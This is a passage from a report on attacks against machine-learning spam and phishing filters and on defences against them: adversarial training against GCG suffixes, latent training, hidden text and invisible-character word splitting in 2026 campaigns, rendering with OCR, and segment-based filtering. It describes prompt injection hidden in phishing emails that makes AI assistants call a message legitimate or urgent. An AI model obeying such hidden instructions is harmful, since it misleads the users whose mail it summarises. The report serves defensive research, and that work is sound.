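The program attacked legitimate messages as well as spam. Spammers can't edit other people's mail, but if only spam had strange endings in the training data, the classifier could learn that a strange ending means spam and might then block a genuine email with a garbled signature. To train phishing detectors, *Every Character Counts* (2025) altered characters in 40% of the phishing emails in the training data and left legitimate emails unchanged. This is closer to what attackers do, but a detector could learn to treat altered characters as a sign of phishing.

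### What the training achieved and what it cost

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Each round used 200 new attacks, so this took only 1,000 attacked messages. Further training brought the success rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered messages usually stayed the same or improved.

Howe and colleagues compared the compute used to attack and defend Pythia spam classifiers with the compute used for pretraining, the original training on general text. Before adversarial training, an attack that used a millionth of the pretraining compute on each message succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, as much as attacking ten messages, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

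Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, but each round took more compute. Canale (2026) quantified this in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* by reanalysing the published data for eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using a method he registered before looking at the results. The compute needed to reduce GCG's success rate on spam to 10% was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.60, while the number of training examples needed was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.42. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute but 62% fewer examples.

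Pretraining compute grows faster with model size than adversarial training compute does, so adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. An owner who already has a large model can protect it with little extra compute. Someone choosing a model for a new filter would still use less compute in total to protect a small one.

The exponent of 0.60 is uncertain because the training procedure changed with model size. Smaller models went through more rounds, with attacks that grew stronger more slowly, and Canale thought this probably inflated their costs. The four smallest models shared the same procedure, but the exponent estimated from them alone, 0.25, was too imprecise to resolve the uncertainty (95% interval −0.37 to 0.87).

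### Cheaper searches inside the network

Producing training examples with GCG takes a lot of computation, because it runs the classifier more than a hundred times to choose one token. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by changing the values in the network's intermediate layers. These values can vary continuously, so the method can follow the gradient directly for a few steps.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared this with their own version of Howe and colleagues' loop. They also worked with the Enron spam task, but the figures here are for film reviews. Compute is given in trillions of operations per training step.

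| Model | Token search: compute | Token search: GCG success rate | Latent training: compute | Latent training: GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 162 | 19% | 29 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 331 | 35% | 66 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3,750 | 58% | 167 | 2% |

Latent training took between 1/22 and 1/5 as much computation per step as training with the token search and gave better protection, even though many of the changes it makes inside the model may not correspond to any real text. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the token search might do better with more rounds, as He and colleagues note. The models with latent training were slightly less accurate on unaltered reviews, at 95% to 96%, compared with 96% to 100%.

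To reduce compute further, He and colleagues calculated the internal changes on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons in some of its layers removed, and trained only a small added component. This used 29.6% less compute than latent training on average, but GCG's success rate rose to between 15% and 33%. When they removed half of the neurons in a test on the Pythia model, GCG succeeded 89% of the time.

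### Attacks that the training did not include

A spammer may use a different attack from the one the owner trained against. Howe and colleagues found that training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, although BEAST's suffixes were two and a half times as long. The training also worked against GCG with 128 repetitions, twice the maximum used in training.

Training on a weak attack gave much less protection against a strong one. Training against RandomToken cut GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and larger models benefited less. This training did not bring GCG's success rate below 15% on any of the four tasks Canale examined. A spam filter's owner should therefore train against the strongest attack they can feasibly run.

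Protection also depended on where GCG inserted its tokens. When it inserted them 90% of the way through the email, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it inserted them at the start, no model was reliably protected, though the researchers ran this test only once per model because it required so much computation.

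One possible reason is that these models process text from left to right, so text at the start can affect how the model represents every later word, while a suffix can't affect the words before it. He and colleagues report that their training, which also used changes near the end of the text, still helped when the attack came at the start or in the middle. A spam filter's owner could vary the position of the changes during training.

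Length may be less of a problem. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained chat models to refuse harmful requests followed by a 20-token GCG suffix. This reduced the success rate of suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment. They also proved, for a much simpler model, a limit on the error that depends on

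√(suffix length in the attack) / (suffix length in training)

By this formula, doubling the length of the adversarial text used in training defends against attacks four times as long. It is unknown whether the same relation holds for spam filters. If it does, training a filter to withstand a long paragraph of added text would take much less computation.

Protection carries over less well between different kinds of edit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found that when models that rank search results or score chatbot answers were trained against one kind of attack, they often remained vulnerable to others. For example, training against swapped words did not protect well against inserted sentences. Training against several kinds of attack together gave stronger protection, sometimes stronger than training only against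 the attack used in the test.

### Who gains when both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also compared how quickly attack and defence improve with more compute. For each Pythia model on the spam task, they plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute GCG needed, per message, for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line on the plot means

attack compute needed = c × (training compute)ˢ

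where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height.

A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training compute doubles the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. The slope was below 1 for every model, so for a model of any given size, attackers gain when both sides increase their compute at the same rate. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would raise the compute the attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more than 2% of the time. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

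A defender can also switch to a larger model. The lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so attacking them took more compute relative to training them. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than training it, even though the slope of each line was below 1. This extrapolates from models with at most 11.6 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues thought that training methods that use less compute, such as latent training, might also raise the slopes.

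The plot compares the compute needed to attack one message with the compute needed to train a filter that protects all of a mail service's users, so equal compute is not the break-even point for a real service. However, a spammer who finds one suffix that works can also send the same advertisement to everyone behind that filter. The plot also leaves out the compute needed to run the filter, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest Pythia model therefore needs about 1,500 times as much compute per email as the smallest.

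The benefit of size also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the compute needed to make Qwen2.5 chat models comply with half of a set of harmful requests. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised this 20-fold for GCG, but only 2.8-fold for an attack that fits the request into ready-made templates. Their totals include the compute used by a separate model that judges the answers, which didn't change in size, so the 2.8-fold figure may understate how much harder the larger model was to attack. Still, the templates eventually succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model. A spammer who has a working attack that needs little compute has little reason to run a search as demanding as GCG.

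### How far the results apply to real spam

The success rates don't show how much spam would get through, because they also count legitimate mail that the classifier labels as spam after the attack. Howe and colleagues' appendix includes a life-insurance advertisement with a random suffix and a legitimate notice about a failed download with a GCG suffix that begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". Since about half of the Enron mail is spam, a rate of 5% could mean that 10% of the spam passes, or that none does and the filter blocks 10% of the legitimate mail.

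Attack success rates can differ greatly between the two directions. In one of He and colleagues' tests on film reviews, random suffixes fooled a trained model more often than GCG did, apparently because they tended to change its verdict from negative to positive. A spam filter with a similar bias towards "legitimate" would be much less safe than the attacks' overall success rate suggests.

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* points out that adding gibberish to the end of an email leaves the spammer's offer intact. But gibberish is conspicuous, so the test for improbable text that Sultana and colleagues tried might catch it. Howe and colleagues measured this improbability, called perplexity, in 21 examples attacked with BEAST. The attack raised the average perplexity of only nine examples, and the highest perplexity within the text of only two. Perplexity varied so much among unaltered texts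 that any threshold would have led to many errors. Howe and colleagues did not report this test for GCG, whose suffixes are probably easier to spot because no language model proposes the words.

GCG also requires the filter's weights, which a mail provider would keep secret. A spammer could run it on another model and hope that the suffix also works on the real filter. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with chat models, suffixes found on a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded on 15% of requests to a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and further searching hardly helped. That rate may be enough for a spammer who can try many versions of an advertisement, though it would be poor for someone who needs one particular message to get through.

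Howe and colleagues tested only attacks that add tokens, and FAR.AI's post left synonym swaps and rephrasing for later work. The low attack success rates after adversarial training therefore do not show that these filters would catch the fluent rewrites that fooled Sultana and colleagues' filters.

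## Hidden text and split words in the email campaigns of 2026

The gibberish that Howe and colleagues added to emails would puzzle anyone who opened one, but a real sender can hide such text from the recipient. Many emails work like small web pages, with a source that contains both the text and instructions for displaying it, and those instructions can keep some of the text off the screen. A filter that reads the source then classifies a different message from the one the recipient sees. In 2026, two email security companies reported large phishing campaigns that exploited this difference.

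### What the two companies found

In July, Barracuda reported that it had detected over a million retail-themed phishing emails since April. The recipient saw an urgent notice about expiring reward points or a gift card. The email's source also contained hidden text made up of random stories, chat and project notes, full of words such as "puppy", "training" and "book". The industry calls this "text salting". The senders hid the text in several ways at once, including shrinking the area that displayed it to nothing and moving it far off the edge of the screen. If a security tool undid one method, the others kept the text hidden.

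In September, *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) described a campaign that offered business loans and credit lines. Its senders put an invisible character inside words such as "funding", so the source contained "fun", the invisible character and "ding", but the recipient still read "funding". The character came from a little-used part of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number.

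Microsoft, where both researchers work, used a rule to search for such characters. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and over 1.3 million the next day. The senders paused at weekends and 8 February was a Sunday, but the company's chart also shows low numbers throughout the preceding week. Daily matches peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. They had fallen by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply after 15 May.

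The loan campaign therefore produced more messages in a day than Barracuda counted in about three months. But the two companies protect different customers, and neither total measures how common these tricks are in email generally.

In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined a small independent sample of 386 phishing emails that people had reported to a French organisation in 2024. Of these, 15.3% hid meaningful text, often copied from news articles, Wikipedia or routine business emails, and 4.2% split words with formatting tags that had no visible effect. Senders were already using invisible characters to break up keywords in 2021, when Microsoft described the practice in *Trend spotting email techniques*.

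### Adding evidence of legitimacy and removing evidence of spam

Hidden text is a good word attack that the recipient can't see. In the mortgage example, hiding "Eugene" and "Oregon" in the source lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, below the threshold of 1.0.

Splitting instead hides a spam word from the filter. If an invisible character breaks up "mortgage", a filter that looks for whole words no longer finds it, and the message loses the 1.5 points the word added. The score drops to 1.0, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so this version also passes.

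Splitting words can only remove evidence of spam that a message already contains. Once "cheap" and "mortgage" are both split, the score is 0, and further splitting can't lower it. But adding hidden words can lower the score as far as the sender likes. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, each added word reduced the spammer's profit, which limited the spammer to 20 words. A hidden word doesn't change the sales pitch, so a sender can just as easily add 400, far more than the certificates for spam filters cover.

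Some filters respond to the proportion of suspicious words instead of adding up weights. Hidden text can mislead these filters even if its words are neutral. Barracuda gives the example of a dangerous 20-word passage inside an invisible 400-word story, where the passage makes up less than 5% of the text.

Neural filters are also vulnerable to both tricks. They usually break text into tokens, and a familiar word like "funding" may be a single token. If an invisible character is inserted in the middle, the filter may instead receive "fun", the character itself, which is rare in its training data, and "ding", unless it removes invisible characters first.

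Hidden text can also mislead a filter indirectly. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, from another seller of email security, shows an English phishing email whose hidden French words led Microsoft's software to record the wrong language. A filter that applies different checks to different languages could then apply the wrong ones. In the same article, a little hidden text changed how GPT-4o mini, a small language model, interpreted a phishing email. In one case, the model described the email as scheduling a meeting instead of requesting action. These are hand-picked examples, so they show that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs.

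### Instructions addressed to a language model

The search rule that found the loan campaign was meant to catch prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to AI assistants. Invisible characters had become a well-known way to do this, because an assistant that reads the source of an email may follow instructions that its user never sees. When Microsoft's researchers looked at a sample of the matching messages, they found split words but no hidden instructions.

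*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a campaign whose emails carried a password-protected attachment and hidden text. The hidden text could make the recipient's AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. Barracuda, which analysed the campaign in October, didn't say how widespread it was.

A hidden story about a puppy can work on a filter that simply counts words, such as naive Bayes, because it changes the evidence the filter uses to classify the message. A hidden instruction works only on a program that may follow instructions in the text it reads, which in the October campaign was an assistant that reads mail after delivery. The message therefore still had to get past the filter by other means.

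If the filter is a language model, a sender can also write instructions to it in the email. When Sultana and colleagues tried this, it almost never worked on GPT-4o but often worked on Llama-3-70B.

### How much the disguises helped

Neither company's report shows how much more spam got past filters because of the disguises. Barracuda's million emails are the ones it detected, and it doesn't estimate how many it missed. It also has a commercial reason to present the technique as dangerous.

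Microsoft says that defences that didn't depend on spotting the invisible character, such as checks on the sender and links, flagged over 99% of the loan campaign's messages, though the company has a reason to present its filters as effective. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* concludes that the evasion failed.

That is probably right for Microsoft's system as a whole, but the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the character. Measuring that would require sending the same messages with and without it and comparing the results. The remaining share, up to 1%, could have been as many as 23,700 messages on the busiest day, and Microsoft doesn't say how many of these reached an inbox. Other companies' filters may have done worse.

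The senders used the character for about three months, then stopped while the wider campaign continued. They may have stopped because it never helped, or because it no longer helped once filters adapted. Inserting a character takes almost no effort, so they could have kept doing it that long without knowing whether it worked.

Dalmiere and colleagues estimated how each trick related to an email's spam score from SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, after allowing for the other tricks in the same email. Neither hidden text nor split words had a statistically significant association with the score, but only 16 of the emails contained split words, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Putting the message's text in an image was the most common trick, found in 47% of the emails, and was associated with a lower score.

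### When the disguise gives the sender away

Splitting a word with invisible characters hides one clue from the filter but can give it a stronger one. Suppose these characters appear in one spam message in 1,000 but only one legitimate message in a million. By the naive Bayes formula, finding one multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 1,000, so the filter can give the character a weight of about 6.9. Splitting "mortgage" then removes 1.5 points from the advertisement's score but adds 6.9, raising it from 2.5 to 7.9.

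The filter can use this clue only if it records the character as a feature and legitimate senders rarely use that character. The first version of Microsoft's rule matched some ordinary mail, all of which contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. Those emoji contain the same invisible characters. Once the rule excluded those flags, the few remaining matches came mostly from security systems and from researchers who were forwarding or testing such messages.

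Hidden text is a weaker clue because legitimate senders hide content too. Cisco Talos found hidden content much more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but marketing emails often contain invisible tracking images, and some include several layouts and display only the one that suits the recipient's screen. A filter that blocked every email with hidden content would therefore block many newsletters. If hidden content appeared in 20% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, its weight would be 1.4, about the same as the weight of "mortgage".

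Filters have long treated disguises as evidence of spam. Virus Bulletin (2006) describes a catalogue of spammers' tricks, and SpamAssassin already had a test for one of them, nicknamed "Hypertextus Interruptus". In Dalmiere and colleagues' sample, emails with badly malformed formatting code received higher spam scores, although senders probably break the code to confuse filters.

Retraining can also turn good words into a sign of spam. When Jorgensen and colleagues added 30 or more good words to half of the spam in their training data, filters became more likely to catch new spam if it contained good words. Spammers can respond by choosing different words, or a different invisible character if they are splitting words. The more ordinary the replacement is, the less it helps a filter recognize spam.

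### Reading what the recipient reads

A filter's owner can also make the filter check the text as it appears on screen. For split words, this means normalising the text, which includes removing invisible characters before the filter looks for words, so that "funding" is whole again. This is easier than the spelling correction that Kulal and colleagues tested. Their program had to guess which word the sender meant, allowing for up to two changed letters, but removing an invisible character requires no guess. The filter should record that the character was there before deleting it, because its presence can help identify spam.

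Removing characters does not help against a hidden story, because the story consists of ordinary words. The filter has to work out which passages the recipient can see. It can interpret the display instructions, but senders combine several methods of concealment to make this difficult. It can also render the email as the picture that would appear on the recipient's screen, then extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR). Microsoft says its filters can do this. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a Barracuda analyst who urged defenders to "focus on the message the recipient sees".

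The idea goes back at least to Bergholz, Paass and colleagues (2008). They compared a program's simulation of the text a reader would see with the text OCR read from the rendered email. A mismatch could reveal a trick that the simulation didn't yet account for.

In *VBSF*, Hossary and Tomasin (2025) built a complete filter this way. Two classifiers process the text that OCR extracts, a neural network classifies the picture, and a final classifier combines their outputs. They used 4,009 legitimate emails and 3,800 spam emails, mostly from the Enron and SpamAssassin collections. Using the rendered text instead of the source raised accuracy from 94% to 96% for naive Bayes, from 80% to 96% for a support vector machine, and by only one percentage point for logistic regression. The complete filter was 98.3% accurate.

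This is weak evidence that the filter resists attack, because the researchers had modified only a few of the emails with spammers' tricks and nobody tried to fool the finished filter. Most of the errors were also of the more harmful kind, legitimate emails that the filter blocked. These seem to have made up 1.2% of all the mail, since the two reported error rates add up to the total error. That would be over 2% of the legitimate mail, which is a lot for a filter that people rely on.

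OCR takes considerable computing power at the scale of a mail service, and it can misread unusual fonts, busy backgrounds or distorted letters. Dalmiere and colleagues saw no deliberate distortion in their sample, but senders would have more reason to try it if more filters relied on OCR.

Rendering also does not stop the ordinary good word attack, because a spammer can still put a paragraph of good words at the bottom of an email where the recipient can see it. But visible good words make the advertisement look odd, so the spammer again has a reason to add as few as possible.

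### Judging the parts of a message separately

The filter that Jorgensen and colleagues proposed in 2008 deals with good words whether they are visible or not. It changes the decision rule instead of the text. The filter divides each email into segments, estimates the probability p that each segment is spam, and combines the estimates:

P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

If the segments are independent, this is the probability that at least one of them is spam. People label whole emails without having to mark which segments are spam, and the training program finds the word weights that make those labels most probable under the formula. Researchers call this multiple-instance learning.

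The most successful version sorts words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, using the same ratio of frequencies as SpamBayes' raw score. If "cheap" and "mortgage" form a group with a spam probability of 0.9, and "Eugene" and "Oregon" form one with a probability of 0.2, the message's probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.92. Adding a hundred more good words lowers the second group's probability almost to zero, but lowers the message's probability only to 0.90. Words added outside the spam-like group can't bring the message's probability below that group's own. In an ordinary linear filter, every added good word lowers the score further.

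The researchers tested this on 36,674 emails from 2006, sorted by date into 11 blocks. They trained each filter on one block and tested it on the next. They added as many as 500 good words to half of the spam, so the overall figures understate the attack's effect on the altered messages. The last column of the table shows the estimated share of altered spam that each filter caught, assuming it still caught unaltered spam at the original rate.

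| How the filter reads a message | Spam caught, no attack | Spam caught, 500 good words | Estimated share of altered spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a whole (logistic regression) | 98.6% | 56.7% | 15% |
| As three groups of words | 96.3% | 92.7% | 89% |
| As two halves, good words at the end | 97.2% | 67.3% | 37% |
| As two halves, good words spread throughout | 97.2% | 50.6% | 4% |

Cutting a message in half makes most sense if spammers put their good words in one short block at the end. A long enough block fills the second half and spills into the first. The spammer can also put three good words before and after every six words of the advertisement, so that each half contains plenty of them. Sorting words by type avoids this weakness because their position makes no difference.

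The method makes the filter somewhat worse on ordinary mail. Without an attack, a random spam message scored higher than a random legitimate one 94.6% of the time with three groups, compared with 98.1% for logistic regression. The genuine letter from a bank in Eugene shows why, since its "mortgage" goes into the spam-like group, where "Eugene" and "Oregon" can no longer offset it.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the filter can still do serious damage with good words. It is simpler to attack the spam-like group directly. If an invisible character splits "mortgage", that group contains only "cheap", and its probability falls. The researchers did not study disguised words, but they suggested that a program could restore them before filtering. Senders can easily combine good words with split words. Barracuda describes both invisible text inside words and whole hidden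 passages.

Jorgensen and colleagues also attacked a filter that works with characters instead of whole words. It compares how well two models, one built from spam and one from legitimate mail, can compress a message. Earlier tests had shown that this kind of filter copes well with disguised words, but it was still vulnerable to good words. With 500 good words added, it caught 70.2% of spam when it read the first 5,000 bytes of each message, and 62.7% when it read 10,000. It did better at its default setting of 2,500 bytes, probably because this cut off some of the good words at the end. A spammer could get around this by putting the good words at the start.

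Even a filter that works on clean text and evaluates each part of a message separately can catch spam only if some part looks like spam. A short, friendly note with a link, the kind of message Graham expected spammers to resort to, may contain nothing suspicious.

### Evidence from the sender and the links

A message's sender and link destinations are harder to disguise than its wording. The loan campaign used hundreds of disposable domains, which accounted for roughly 96% of the messages that matched Microsoft's rule. The domain names recombined a few words such as "capital", "boost" and "funding", and the domains' mail stopped almost completely every weekend. These patterns would have been just as visible if the senders had rewritten every sentence.

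Such evidence was probably the main reason the split words achieved so little against Microsoft, though Microsoft didn't report how much each defence contributed. The defences it listed for the 99% figure also include classifiers that may have analysed the text.

However, senders can benefit from another company's good reputation. The loan emails went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, and most of their links led first to the service's own tracking addresses. A filter that blocked those addresses would also block other customers' newsletters. ActiveCampaign said its checks give the same result whether or not a message contains invisible characters. If that was already true in February, the characters didn't help the senders get past those checks, but their mail still went out for months.

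The retail campaign used hacked websites and lookalike domains, which the attackers had set up to pass standard authentication. Passing shows that the domain authorised the message, but not whether its owner is honest or still controls it.

Defenders can also act against the infrastructure behind a campaign. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes an operation in March against Tycoon2FA, a phishing kit. Messages linked to the kit averaged 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 and fell to 1.2 million in June 2026. Some of its users may have moved to other tools, so total phishing probably fell by less.
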